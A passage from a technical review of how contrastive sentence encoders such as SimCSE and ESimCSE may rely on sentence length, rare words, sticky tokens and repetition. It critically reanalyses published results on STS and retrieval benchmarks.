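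SimCSE averaged 76.25 on the seven tests, compared with 72.05 for the best earlier method. Gao and colleagues also tried altering the training text, and compared the results on the STS-B development set, which they used to choose settings. Plain SimCSE scored 82.5. Cropping away 10% of the sentence gave 77.8 and deleting one word gave 75.9, although both make the lengths unequal. Replacing a word with a synonym gave 77.4. Unequal lengths are therefore not enough to improve an encoder, but these results don't refute the length explanation. Deleting a word can change the meaning, and after a crop of exactly 10% the length of the positive is still easy to predict.

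### The length gap and word repetition

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *ESimCSE*, suspected that SimCSE had learned to treat sentences of similar length as similar in meaning. They split the sentence pairs in each STS test into those whose lengths differed by at most three and those whose lengths differed by more, then compared the published SimCSE model's cosines with the human ratings, both on a scale up to 100. The cosines exceeded the ratings by an average of 18.18 points in the first group and 16.34 in the second, a difference of 1.84 points.

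Their remedy was to repeat some sub-words (the pieces into which BERT splits text) in one copy of each sentence. The number of repetitions is random, from zero up to 32% of the sentence's length or two, whichever is larger, so a sentence of 20 sub-words can gain up to six. This keeps the meaning almost intact, but it only weakens the length clue. If 32 lengths were equally common and zero to six repetitions were equally likely, the length of one copy would still give about 1.6 nats of information about the length of the other, compared with 3.5 nats without repetition.

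The full method, ESimCSE, also uses momentum contrast, which adds negatives from a queue of 160 embeddings that a slowly changing copy of the encoder computed for recent batches. With both changes, the average correlation rose from 76.25 to 78.27, and the gap between the two groups of pairs fell from 1.84 to 0.71. A positive gap means that the model overrated pairs of similar length more than other pairs. The table breaks these averages down by test.

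| Test | Gap, SimCSE | Gap, ESimCSE | Rise in correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS12 | 0.36 | −0.96 | 5.00 |
| STS13 | 7.07 | 4.83 | 0.86 |
| STS14 | 7.63 | 6.99 | 2.87 |
| STS15 | 0.24 | −1.81 | 1.75 |
| STS16 | −4.83 | −5.39 | 0.25 |
| STS-B | 0.79 | −0.59 | 3.32 |
| SICK-R | 1.67 | 1.91 | 0.07 |

On STS16 the gap is reversed, with SimCSE overrating pairs of different lengths more than pairs of similar length. After word repetition, the gap is negative on four of the seven tests. The average gap shrank mainly because positive and negative gaps cancelled out more fully. The average absolute gap fell only from 3.23 to 3.21.

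The improvements also correlate only weakly with SimCSE's gap across the seven tests (0.12). STS12 and STS-B improved most, although the gap was below one point on both, while STS13 had a gap of seven points and improved by less than one. If the improvements were due to removing a length bias, we would expect the largest ones on the tests where the bias was worst.

The gap may not measure a length bias, because the two groups of pairs could differ in their human ratings. For example, an encoder could ignore length and give each pair a cosine of 0.3 plus 0.6 times its rating, with ratings scaled from 0 to 1. It would overrate a pair rated 0.2 by 22 points and underrate a pair rated 0.8 by 2 points. If pairs of similar length had an average rating 0.05 lower than the rest, this encoder would show a gap of 2 points, slightly more than SimCSE's. Comparing only pairs with the same rating would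 have avoided the problem.

### Other ways of changing length

Wu and colleagues tried several alternatives on the STS-B development set.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| SimCSE | 82.45 |
| SimCSE with word repetition | 84.09 |
| SimCSE with the queue of negatives | 83.98 |
| Both (ESimCSE) | 84.85 |
| Batches of similar length, seven versions | 81.92 to 83.00 |
| Inserting stop-words | 81.72 |
| Inserting a blank placeholder | 83.08 |
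| Inserting words that BERT predicts | 84.18 |

Batching sentences of similar length should be a good test, since it makes length less useful without altering any text. Robinson and colleagues' idealised theory predicts that an encoder gains nothing from a feature that all the candidates share. Yet scores with this batching stayed close to SimCSE's. Wu and colleagues suggest that sentences shuffled only within a length group are not compared with each other enough. That could be true of small groups, but a large group would still provide a fresh set of 63 negatives for nearly every batch.

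A likelier reason is that the grouping barely matched the sentences' lengths. Six versions split the sentences into two groups, with a cutoff between three and eight. The seventh used six groups, the last of which contained every sentence of length eight or more. Most Wikipedia sentences are probably longer than that, so a ten-word anchor could still have a thirty-word negative. The experiment is weak evidence against the length explanation. A much better test would be to use, for instance, batches in which every sentence had exactly 20 tokens.

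The stop-word result is harder to explain away, because inserting words such as "the" changes the length just as repetition does, but it lowered the score. The comparison may be even less favourable than it looks, because these runs apparently included the queue of negatives. Its figure for repeating sub-words is 84.85, which is the score of the complete method. If the queue was included, the proper baseline is 83.98. Against that baseline, inserting stop-words lowered the score by 2.26 points and placeholders by 0.90, while predicted words raised it by 0.20 and repeated sub-words by 0.87. All four methods make one copy longer, so the choice of what to insert evidently matters a lot. Removing the length clue may still have helped every time, with the stop-words doing enough damage to outweigh the benefit.

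Wu and colleagues also checked whether repetition had created a new bias towards sentences with repeated words. They paired each of 100 sentences with another that shared about 15% of its tokens, then repeated the shared words in the second sentence. Average similarity rose by 0.68 points under SimCSE and by only 0.05 under ESimCSE. This is reassuring but expected, since ESimCSE was trained to ignore repetition.

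### Differences between random seeds

Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Key Aspects of Fine-Tuning in Sentence Embeddings*, trained SimCSE with ten random seeds. Scores on the STS-B development set averaged 80.90, with a standard deviation of 1.40. The difference between two runs would then have a standard deviation of about 2.0, larger than the 1.64 points that word repetition added.

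The published SimCSE model, at 82.45, was one of the luckier runs, so the comparison wasn't necessarily biased in favour of repetition. But the ESimCSE settings seem to be the best of many noisy results, and choosing settings that way makes a method look better than it is. A queue 2.5 times the batch size gave 84.85, while queues of 2 and 3 times gave 83.03 and 82.66. At five other repetition rates, the score was between 82.01 and 83.62.

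The average of the seven tests is less noisy. Jung and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.81 for SimCSE and 0.91 for ESimCSE, so the improvement of 2.02 is about 1.7 times the standard deviation of a difference between two runs. *Non-Linguistic Supervision for Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings* gives similar figures for SimCSE, with a mean of 75.74 and a standard deviation of 0.90 across five seeds in a 2022 experiment. When the starting model was RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, the standard deviation was only 0.18. ESimCSE improved on SimCSE by 0.87 with RoBERTa, which makes it more likely that the full method has a real advantage.

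*JTCSE* (2025) reports that it could not reproduce the published scores for SimCSE or ESimCSE. SimCSE reached only about 74 with the official code and default settings. *TNCSE* (Zong, Shi and colleagues, 2025) combined two encoders for each method, and ESimCSE then led SimCSE by only about half a point, at 78.51 against 77.97.

Zong and colleagues also tested the methods on 30 retrieval tasks, where a query and the text it should find often have very different lengths. ESimCSE scored 21.13 and SimCSE 18.98, as we would expect if SimCSE had a harmful length bias. But InfoCSE, which adds a word-prediction task instead of changing length, scored 21.54, so the improvement isn't specific to changing length. Neither of the 2025 papers repeated the comparison between pairs of similar length and pairs of different lengths.

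### Mapping every sentence to the same length

Tan, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *A Sentence is Worth 128 Pseudo Tokens*, tested SimCSE on sentence pairs for which length was misleading. From the STS12 through STS16 tests, they selected similar sentences whose lengths differed by more than five words and dissimilar sentences whose lengths differed by fewer than two. SimCSE's average correlation was 71.1 on these pairs, compared with 76.9 on the complete tests. The largest drop was on STS15, from 80.91 to 70.27.

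An encoder that relied on length would do worse on these pairs, but one that didn't might also do worse. When one of two similar sentences is much longer, it often contains details the other lacks, which makes their similarity harder to judge. Tan and colleagues had no control, such as a random selection of pairs with the same ratings.

The other test changed the point at which SimCSE cuts off long training sentences. With the usual limit of 32 tokens, all longer sentences are cut to the same length. Raising the limit makes the negatives differ more in length, while the two sentences in each positive pair still match. The average score fell from 76.25 to 75.20 at 64 tokens and was 75.29 at 128. This agrees with the length explanation, but a fall of one point is within the usual variation between seeds. Gao and colleagues had also tuned their other settings for the shorter limit, which could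 explain the fall too.

Tan and colleagues' method, PT-BERT, represents every sentence as a sequence of the same length during training. It learns 128 vectors, called pseudo-tokens, that don't correspond to any words. Attention, the operation by which a transformer mixes information between tokens, computes a weighted average of the sentence's token vectors for each pseudo-token. Another attention step maps these averages back to an embedding of the sentence. A slowly changing copy of the encoder produces the positive in the same way, and a queue supplies extra negatives. The pseudo-tokens aren't needed after training.

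PT-BERT averaged 77.74 on the seven tests, compared with 75.46 for the same set-up without pseudo-tokens. It beat SimCSE by 3.36 points on the pairs with misleading lengths and by 1.63 points on the five complete tests they came from, so about half of its advantage on those pairs was a general improvement.

It isn't clear that the equal lengths were responsible for the rest. The token vectors contain information about position, and averaging them doesn't necessarily remove it. Also, any fixed number of pseudo-tokens gives all sentences the same length, but only 128 worked well. With 64, 90, 256 and 360 pseudo-tokens, the scores were 75.88, 76.48, 75.55 and 75.75, an average of less than half a point above the version without pseudo-tokens.

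In the same paper, adding word repetition to the version without pseudo-tokens lowered the average from 75.46 to 75.08 and the development score from 82.03 to 81.82. That version already had a queue of negatives, so the experiment closely resembles ESimCSE. The result might depend on other settings or on how many words were repeated, which the paper doesn't specify.

### Varying more than length

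Wu, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *PCL*, objected that word repetition creates a shortcut of its own, since the altered sentence keeps the same vocabulary in the same order. They gave each sentence nine positives, made by dropout and by shuffling, reversing, repeating and deleting words, and trained two encoders to match each other's outputs. The average score over five seeds was 78.14. When all nine positives came from dropout, and so had equal lengths, it was 77.14, still 0.89 above the published SimCSE score. The more varied positives added one point, but we can't attribute all of it to the length clue, because shuffling and reversing don't change length.

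In *DebCSE*, Miao, Du and Zhang (2023) listed sentence length among several biases in contrastive training and tried to reduce them together. They measured how many words paired sentences share, as a fraction of the longer sentence, but did not measure length bias itself. In SimCSE, this fraction was 1.0 for positives and 0.09 for negatives, compared with 0.38 and 0.28 in a collection of human-written pairs. Shared words alone were therefore almost enough to distinguish positives from negatives in SimCSE, regardless of how the encoder used length.

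DebCSE generates possible positives by summarising a sentence or by translating it into another language and back. It favours those that keep the original's meaning but are far from it in edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. For negatives, it favours a different meaning and a small edit distance. Edit distance is never less than the difference in length, so in principle this selection discourages the model from relying on length as well as on shared words.

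In practice, the formula gives edit distance very little influence. Each possible negative gets a weight

$$w = (1-\lambda)\,S_{\text{surface}} + \lambda\,(1-S_{\text{meaning}}),$$

where both similarities lie between 0 and 1, and its chance of selection is proportional to $e^{w}$. The best setting was $\lambda = 0.8$, at which surface similarity can change $w$ by at most 0.2. A negative with a very similar surface is then at most 1.22 times as likely to be chosen as one with a very different surface. A preliminary filter, which keeps only sentences with a SimCSE similarity between 0.25 and 0.75, probably does much more to determine the negatives.

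DebCSE averaged 80.33 on the seven tests. The average fell to 78.82 without its method of choosing positives, 78.96 without its method of choosing negatives, and 79.43 without its change to the loss. Selecting by meaning alone gave 79.46. None of these comparisons separates length from word overlap, and the new positives differ from the originals in wording and grammar too, so the results support using realistic pairs more strongly than any particular claim about length.

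### How much of the improvement is due to length

Jung and colleagues trained classifiers on embeddings from successive stages of SimCSE training. Accuracy at predicting sentence length fell at first and then recovered, while accuracy at predicting which words a sentence contained rose throughout. This suggests that individual words were a more important shortcut than length, since we might expect training to make the main shortcut easier to predict from the embeddings. It doesn't prove that SimCSE doesn't use length, because BERT's embeddings already contained information about length before contrastive training.

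Jung and colleagues also improved SimCSE without changing the length of its positives. They added a penalty that makes the embeddings vary along fewer directions, which raised the average score from 76.25 to 78.03. The penalty raised ESimCSE's score by only 0.15, to 78.41, so ESimCSE's advantage shrank from two points to 0.38. SimCSE may therefore be able to get most of the benefit of ESimCSE's word repetition and queue by other means. Jung and colleagues don't have a theory of why the penalty works, so it could conceivably reduce reliance on length as well.

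On the development set, ESimCSE gained 2.40 points in total. Word repetition added 1.64 points on its own, but only 0.87 when the queue was already in place. If the proportions were the same on the seven tests, repetition contributed between 0.7 and 1.4 points of the original 2.02-point improvement. Removing the length clue can't account for all of this contribution, because repetition also makes the two copies differ in their tokens and positions. Given the results for stop-words, the individual tests and the failed trial by Tan and colleagues, my guess is that length accounts for less than one point, and possibly none.

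Researchers could narrow this down by repeating the same number of sub-words in both copies of a sentence, but choosing different sub-words in each. The copies would then differ as they do in ESimCSE, but have equal lengths. If this method worked as well as ordinary repetition over several seeds, removing the length clue would not be the reason for the improvement.

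## Measurements of the weight given to rare and common words

Jung and colleagues found that SimCSE training makes it easier to tell from an embedding which words the sentence contained. But rare words would be a shortcut only if training made the embedding depend more on them than on common words. The evidence on this for sentence encoders is fairly direct, but it is more informative about the contrast between words like "guitar" and "is" than about truly rare words.

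### Word frequency before contrastive training

BERT learns by predicting hidden words from their context, and it stores a fixed vector for every item in its vocabulary. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) found that these vectors depend on word frequency. The vectors for the hundred most common words had an average norm of 0.95, compared with 1.45 for words ranked beyond the 5,000th. Rare words were also farther from their three nearest neighbours, at an average distance of 1.30, compared with 0.77 for the most common words.

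The prediction task gives a likely reason. BERT scores a word $x$ in a context $c$ by the dot product of two vectors, which in a well-trained model is approximately

$$h_c^\top w_x \approx \mathrm{PMI}(x,c) + \ln p(x) + \lambda_c.$$

Here PMI is the pointwise mutual information of the word and the context, $p(x)$ is the word's overall frequency, and $\lambda_c$ depends only on the context. If two words have the same PMI with the context, but one makes up 5% of all text and the other 0.01%, their scores must differ by 6.2 solely because of their frequencies.

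Vectors with larger norms count for more in an average. Rare words have larger norms in BERT, so averaging its word vectors gives them some extra weight. Other models may give rare words less weight. *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) found rare words near the origin and frequent words far from it.

Jiang, Jiao and colleagues (2022), in *PromptBERT*, tested whether common words make sentence embeddings worse. They embedded each sentence as the average of its fixed token vectors, with and without the 36 most frequent tokens. Leaving those tokens out raised the average correlation on the seven similarity tests from 56.0 to 59.7 for BERT and from 55.9 to 65.4 for RoBERTa, even though they included some useful words, such as "dog", "woman" and "playing".

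But Jiang and colleagues also found that pieces of rarer words could hurt performance. BERT's tokenizer keeps most common words whole and splits many rarer ones into pieces. When the researchers removed every piece after the first as well, BERT's score rose again, to 62.2, while RoBERTa's fell slightly. Extra weight on a rare word helps only if the model represents that word well.

Li and colleagues linked the frequency problem to anisotropy, the crowding of vectors into a narrow cone where any two have a high cosine similarity. Jiang and colleagues disagreed because RoBERTa's token vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.02, compared with 0.44 for BERT's, yet removing common tokens improved RoBERTa far more.

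Miao and colleagues describe contrastive training as reducing frequency bias. This could be consistent with a growing reliance on rare words, because training could stop grouping words by frequency while making the sentence embedding depend more on the rare ones.

### How much each word contributes

Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words*, measured word weights in nine trained encoders and the three pretrained models behind them. Their main method was integrated gradients, which starts from a blank sentence of padding tokens and moves gradually towards the real word vectors. For an output $f$, an input coordinate $x_i$ and its blank value $b_i$, the contribution is

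$$(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{b+\alpha(x-b)}\,d\alpha.$$

If $f(x)=x^2$ and $x$ goes from 0 to 3, the contribution of $x$ is 9, which is the whole change in the output. With several inputs, the contributions add up to the total change. Kurita and colleagues combined the contributions of each word's coordinates into one weight and divided it by the average weight in the sentence.

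They then used linear regression to measure how much of the variation in weight is explained by a word's self-information, $-\ln P(w)$, where $P(w)$ is the word's frequency. Self-information is close to the inverse document frequency in tf-idf. As a check, they repeated the analysis with SHAP, which masks different combinations of words and measures the effect on the embedding. The table gives the percentage of variation explained in 3,000 sentences from STS-B.

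| Pretrained model and trained encoder | Gradients, before | Gradients, after | SHAP, before | SHAP, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (start marker), SimCSE | 0.2 | 37.9 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| BERT (average), SBERT | 29.9 | 28.4 | 1.4 | 14.1 |
| RoBERTa (start marker), SimCSE | 1.9 | 36.1 | 3.2 | 11.9 |
| RoBERTa (average), SRoBERTa | 4.7 | 39.2 | 0.1 | 20.0 |
| MPNet (average), all-mpnet-base-v2 | 1.4 | 22.4 | 0.6 | 37.0 |

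"Start marker" means that the embedding comes from a special token at the beginning of the sentence, and "average" means that it comes from all the tokens. With integrated gradients, the slope for SimCSE on BERT was 0.103. Assuming natural logarithms, a word 1,000 times rarer than another would get extra weight equal to 0.7 times the average word's weight. Under tf-idf, the extra weight would be about 1.2 times the average if the average word had 6 nats of self-information, so SimCSE seems to give rare words less extra weight than tf-idf does.

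The jump from 0.2% to 37.9% probably exaggerates the effect of contrastive training. An untrained start marker is a poor summary of a sentence, and when Kurita and colleagues averaged BERT's token embeddings instead, the weights already rose with word rarity before contrastive training. SBERT and SRoBERTa also learned from a classification loss, which they treat as roughly contrastive. I find the MPNet comparison the most convincing, because the embedding is an average both before and after training and both methods show a large increase.

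The methods give conflicting results for SimCSE on BERT, where SHAP showed almost no relationship. The conflict matters because SimCSE is the closest of these models to pure instance discrimination. A version of SimCSE trained on labelled sentence pairs reached 23.3% with SHAP, so the choice of positives may affect the result. Kurita and colleagues trust integrated gradients more and note that other researchers have called SHAP unreliable, but they tried only one starting point for integrated gradients, a blank sentence.

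It is also unclear how far the result applies to rare words. In the examples, SimCSE increased the weight of "guitar", "hat", "child" and "horse" and reduced that of "is" and the full stop. Much of the correlation could come from a difference between nouns and grammatical words, even if "horse" and "zeppelin" had equal weight. The frequencies also came from the same few thousand sentences, so a word that is extremely rare in general and one that is only uncommon could each appear once and get the same value.

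Their theoretical argument involves a second quantity, information gain. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of words in sentences that contain $w$ and the distribution in all sentences. It is small for "the", which appears in sentences about anything, and larger for a technical term. The argument assumes an encoder that averages word vectors and compares sentences by dot product, with the anchor itself as the positive. The score for two sentences is then the average of the dot products between their words. This allows a bound on the training objective that treats each pair of words separately, and the bound has the same form as the objective of word2vec, an older method for learning word vectors. At the bound's optimum,

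$$\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 \approx \mathrm{KL}\left(P_{\text{sent}}(\cdot\mid w)\,\Vert\,P(\cdot)\right).$$

A word with an information gain of 8 nats would have a norm of 4, and one with 0.5 nats a norm of 1, so the first would count four times as much in the average. But the best solution for the bound may not be the best for the objective. The proof also doesn't cover cosine similarity or the mixing of information between tokens in a transformer.

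### Larger language models

Embedders built from large language models also come to emphasise informative words. Nie, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *A Text is Worth Several Tokens*, gave every vocabulary item a score by multiplying text embeddings by the matrix that the original language model uses to choose its next token. For a text about the release of a video game, the original models gave high scores mostly to words such as "and" and "the", while the adapted embedders gave them to words such as "game" and "November". "Nintendo" also scored highly, although the text doesn't contain it, which suggests that the embeddings reflect the subject as well as the literal words.

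The pattern appeared in all eight embedders that Nie and colleagues examined. Two of these had no contrastive training and relied on a prompt to give the text's meaning in one word, so the pattern can arise without contrastive training. In several of the trained models, the main change was a large decrease along a single direction of the embedding space. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) also traces frequent tokens to particular directions and reports that filtering out those directions improves embeddings from language models.

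*Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) replaced each token with its nearest neighbour in the embedding space. Replacing a rarer word moved the embeddings further. Li and colleagues found that rare words are further from their nearest neighbours than common words are, so the larger shift doesn't necessarily mean that the model gives rare words more weight.

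### Sticky tokens

A few tokens can distort an embedding much more than their meaning would justify. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) call these "sticky tokens" in *Sticking to the Mean*. One example is the Romanian word "lucrarea". Adding it repeatedly to one of two sentences moves their similarity under the base version of Sentence-T5 to about 0.8, the average similarity between that model's tokens.

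Formally, let $u$ be this average, and let $I(s_2,t,n)$ be the sentence $s_2$ with $n$ copies of the token $t$ inserted. The token is sticky if

$$\left|\mathrm{Sim}(s_1, I(s_2,t,n))-u\right|\le\epsilon$$

for every pair of sentences, whether the copies go at the start, at the end or in random positions. The researchers set the tolerance $\epsilon$ separately for each model.

Testing every token on every pair would take too long, so the researchers kept only sentence pairs with a similarity below $u$ and discarded tokens that ordinary text could never produce. They inserted eight copies of each remaining token into a sentence from each of five sampled pairs, and scored the token by how consistently it raised the similarity. They then tested the top 2% on all the remaining pairs. For Sentence-T5 base, which has a vocabulary of 32,100 tokens, 642 reached this final test and 21 passed. Across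 40 models from 14 families, 868 passed.

Some sticky tokens were ordinary words, such as "human", "carpet" and "hello". About 7% were special markers, and 22% contained characters from outside the standard English alphabet.

To measure the effect on retrieval, the researchers added tokens amounting to 10% of each text's length. On NFCorpus, a collection of medical texts, Sentence-T5 base scored 28.6 originally, 28.5 with ordinary tokens and 13.7 with sticky ones. Of the eleven models tested, four scored between 4.6 and 14.8 points lower with sticky tokens than with ordinary ones, and the other seven differed by at most 1.4 points.

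This work does not show that contrastive training causes stickiness, because the researchers tested only finished embedding models and not the pretrained models they were built from. "Lucrarea" is sticky in the base versions of Sentence-T5, GTR and Instructor, which all derive from the pretrained model T5, so the problem may have started in pretraining. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest tokenizer design, poor coverage in pretraining and anisotropy as possible causes. They also found that sticky tokens in Sentence-T5 base more often received a very large share of attention.

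Sticky tokens also have a different effect from "zeppelin" in the topic model. A rare word that appears in only one of two texts should normally make them less similar, whereas a sticky token makes unrelated sentences more similar. Sticky tokens are therefore better evidence that one token can dominate an embedding than that encoders match documents by their rare words.

### Names as incidental rare words

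Names are a more natural test, because changing a character's name usually leaves the plot intact. In *What is in a name?*, Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025) compared a short story in which Alejandro feeds an injured bird with two others: a paraphrase in which Jelani feeds the bird, and a story in which Alejandro eats it. Thirteen of 14 embedding models gave the two Alejandro stories a higher similarity score than the original and its paraphrase.

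Words other than the name could also lead a model to prefer the wrong story. Both Alejandro stories contain "injured bird" and "food", while the Jelani story has "wounded bird" and "meal".

Their larger experiment avoids this problem. They made 20 versions of each film summary by swapping the names of people and countries, and compared all 190 pairs of versions. The average cosine ranged from 0.68 to 0.89 across the models, and the results for book summaries were similar. Only the names changed, so they must have caused the differences.

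Manchanda and Shivaswamy argue that the cosine should be close to 1, but comparing it with the cosine between summaries of different plots would be more useful. An average of 0.75 would be a minor problem if unrelated summaries scored 0.1, but a serious one if they scored 0.7. Changing the country may also change the story's setting in a way that matters. Manchanda and Shivaswamy also didn't test the models before contrastive training, so we don't know whether training made them more sensitive to names.

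### When rare-word weighting helps

Search engines give rare words more weight because they are often specific. *Latent Terms* (2026) applies this idea to neural retrievers by extracting features from their representations and scoring them with BM25, a standard search formula that, like tf-idf, gives more weight to rarer terms. This can produce better results than the retriever's own similarity score. The features reflect both particular words and broader meanings, so the benefit isn't limited to literal matches.

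Whether the weighting helps depends on what the rare word refers to and what the user wants. Suppose that "methotrexate", "paracetamol", "Alejandro" and "Jelani" each occur in one document in 10,000, and that every other word below occurs in one in 20. As in the theory section, the four rare words have a weight of 9.2 and the others a weight of 3.0. The table gives the cosine with equal weights and with tf-idf.

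| Original text | Compared with | Equal weights | Tf-idf |
|---|---|---|---|
| methotrexate caused liver damage | methotrexate relieved joint pain | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| methotrexate caused liver damage | paracetamol caused liver damage | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Alejandro fed wounded bird | Alejandro repaired old car | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Alejandro fed wounded bird | Jelani fed wounded bird | 0.75 | 0.24 |

Tf-idf correctly ranks the other methotrexate text first for a pharmacist collecting reports on the drug, but it ranks the story about Jelani last, even though a reader looking for similar plots needs it. No weighting based on frequency alone can rank both correctly, because the word frequencies are the same in both cases. Typing errors and boilerplate cause the same difficulty as names, since two documents that both contain "recieved" may have nothing in common except that rare word.

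Information gain could distinguish the two cases. "Methotrexate" makes other medical words much more likely, while "Alejandro" is less useful for predicting the rest of the text. However, Kurita and colleagues measured word weights with integrated gradients and found that, in all nine trained encoders, the weights followed self-information slightly more closely than information gain. For SimCSE on BERT, the figures were 37.9% for self-information and 32.4% for information gain. This hints that encoders may respond to rarity itself, although information gain is hard to estimate for a word that appears only once or twice.

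A better test would use drug names and personal names matched for frequency and token count. Researchers could replace each name in a document with another of the same kind, leaving the other words unchanged, and measure how far this moves the embedding, once before contrastive training and once after. If training increased the encoder's sensitivity to both kinds of name equally, it would be rewarding rarity regardless of subject. A much larger increase for drug names would suggest that the encoder had learned which rare words are informative.

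## Audits of trained embedding and retrieval models

Several groups have audited trained models by altering texts and checking whether the score changes, much as Manchanda and Shivaswamy did when they swapped names. They repeated a text, padded it with unrelated sentences, moved a sentence to the end or wrote a name differently. If the score changes but the relevant meaning doesn't, the model is responding to surface features. The cause is harder to identify because most of these models were pretrained as language models and then trained on pairs of queries and documents. Instance discrimination may have had little to do with their biases.

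### Repeating a text

The simplest alteration is the length attack. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) studied it in contrastive encoders in *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics*. They joined $m$ copies of a text end to end, which adds no information and would leave a tf-idf vector scaled to unit length unchanged.

MiniLM, a small pretrained transformer, was first trained with InfoNCE on pairs of duplicate Quora questions. With $m = 100$, the cosine similarity between "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" rose from 0.06 to 0.42. For the matching questions "what is natural language processing?" and "what is computational linguistics?", it rose from 0.50 to 0.63. Similarities also generally rose across STS-B sentence pairs.

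The matching pair still scored higher after the attack, but its lead shrank from 0.44 to 0.21. The attack also used texts far longer than those the encoder was trained on. The Quora questions averaged 14 tokens and 98.5% had fewer than 30, whereas a hundred copies of even a four-token question make 400 tokens. The result is therefore better evidence that the encoder generalises poorly to unfamiliar lengths than that it relies on length in ordinary sentences. Xiao and colleagues also mention earlier experiments in which repeating only one of the two texts raised their similarity, whereas an encoder that matched texts by length should have lowered it.

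Their explanation starts from attention. Each token distributes its attention in proportion to exponentiated scores, and the start marker at the front of the text also receives a share. Repetition copies the words but not the marker. Let $l_d$ be the exponentiated score of one word, $l_c$ that of the marker, and $L$ the sum over the original text, including the marker. The $m$ copies of the word together receive

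$$\frac{m\,l_d}{mL-(m-1)\,l_c} \;=\; \frac{l_d}{L-\frac{m-1}{m}\,l_c},$$

which is more than the original share, $l_d/L$. Suppose the marker has a score of 2, one dominant word has 4 and three other words have 1 each. A hundred copies raise the dominant word's share from 44% to 57%, and the share of each other word from 11% to 14%.

When a text is repeated, its dominant word gains the most influence on the embedding. Earlier work found that contrastive training lets a few content words dominate a sentence and pulls the vectors of the other tokens towards them. Xiao and colleagues argue that repetition strengthens this pull at every layer. Consistent with this, the token vectors of a repeated text in the trained MiniLM lay closer to their average than those of the original text did.

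But the calculation explains less than it seems to, because repetition doesn't change the balance among the words. The dominant word gets four times the attention of each other word both before and after. The words can gain only the attention that the marker loses, and in the example a second copy already removes almost half of the marker's share.

The derivation also assumes that positions contribute little. Without positions or special markers, a transformer that averages its token vectors would give the repeated text the same embedding as the original, since the average over a hundred identical copies equals the average over one. The effect must therefore come from the markers, the positions or both. MiniLM rarely processed anything beyond position 30 in its contrastive training, so the unfamiliar positions could well matter more than the markers.

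### Training on repeated sentences

The proposed remedy, LA(SER)³, trains the model on repeated sentences. The anchor is a sentence, and the positive is the same sentence repeated a random number of times, up to 256 tokens in total. A ten-token sentence can thus appear between one and 25 times. In a variant for longer texts, the repeated sentence is the anchor and the rest of its document is the positive.

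Xiao and colleagues evaluated the encoders on 14 search collections from the BEIR benchmark. The table compares versions of MiniLM trained with and without repetition. The scores are nDCG@10 multiplied by 100, and nDCG@10 is highest when the most relevant documents come first among the top ten results. MS MARCO is a large collection of search queries and passages, but these runs used only the passages.

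| Training text and positive | Without repetition | With repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, the same sentence | 12.63 | 18.16 |
| MS MARCO, the same sentence | 11.77 | 12.65 |
| MS MARCO, the rest of the document | 19.15 | 20.87 |

Starting from BERT, the method scored 25.94, compared with 21.97 for the published SimCSE model. SimCSE was trained on shorter inputs with a smaller batch size, which may account for part of the difference. ESimCSE, which repeats sub-words to vary length, scored 18.32, below SimCSE. Zong and colleagues found the opposite order on their 30 retrieval tasks, so it isn't clear that repeating sub-words helps with search.

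A further experiment on Wikipedia sentences gives better evidence about length as a clue. Always doubling the sentence scored 15.23, about halfway between the scores for no repetition and for a random number of repetitions. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the encoder overfits to a fixed number. A length shortcut would also explain the result, because an encoder can still identify a positive by length if the positive is always twice as long as its anchor. With random repetition, cutting the limit from 256 tokens to 64 lowered the score only to 17.78, so unpredictable length seems to have mattered more than exposure to long texts.

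This is better evidence of a length shortcut than the attack, though it comes from one small model, and random repetition also produces much longer positives than doubling. Repetition did not always improve results either. On MS MARCO, it lowered the average from 11.27 to 10.13 when the anchor was a random sentence from the passage instead of the first.

### Why long texts can end up with similar embeddings

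Most long documents use a wider variety of words than short ones, rather than more copies of the same words. The embeddings of long documents can crowd together, an effect called length-induced collapse. One explanation treats attention as a low-pass filter, which preserves the average of a signal and weakens the differences within it. Each layer replaces a token's vector with a weighted average over the text, and in a long text the other tokens together have more of the weight.

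Suppose that every token gives its own vector 20 times the weight of any other. In a text of $n$ tokens, the fraction of a token's difference from the average that survives one layer is

$$\frac{19}{19+n}.$$

The share of the difference that survives is 66% for ten tokens but under 4% for 500. After several layers, little remains except the average. The theory predicts that embeddings of long texts, unlike those of short texts, occupy a narrow region and are therefore less useful in later tasks. The remedy adds a temperature to the attention scores (separate from the temperature in InfoNCE) and needs no retraining. In this example, a temperature of 0.5 would raise the ratio from 20 to 400, and 44% of the difference would survive in the 500-token text.

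Real transformers also add each layer's input back to its output, so the differences fade more slowly than this. The argument doesn't establish that different texts end up close together either, since all the tokens of a football report could converge on one vector and all the tokens of a banking note on another far from it.

In *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) attribute crowding among embeddings to changes of meaning within a text combined with pooling, the step that merges token vectors into one. For example, an article that moves from a match to players' wages and then to stadium finance has an average vector similar to those of many other articles. In experiments that separated length from content, they found that these shifts were the main predictor of severe crowding, and that crowding harmed retrieval only when strong shifts had caused it. Their account probably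 doesn't cover the length attack, because MiniLM's similarities rose even when the text was one sentence repeated a hundred times, which contains no shift in meaning.

Both explanations matter for the question of shortcuts because neither requires length to be a clue in the training task. An encoder's similarities could depend on length simply because of how it averages, even if length never helped it find a positive.

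### Short documents and literal matches

A dense retriever embeds the query and each document separately and ranks the documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. A search engine can compute the document vectors in advance, which makes the method fast enough for very large collections.

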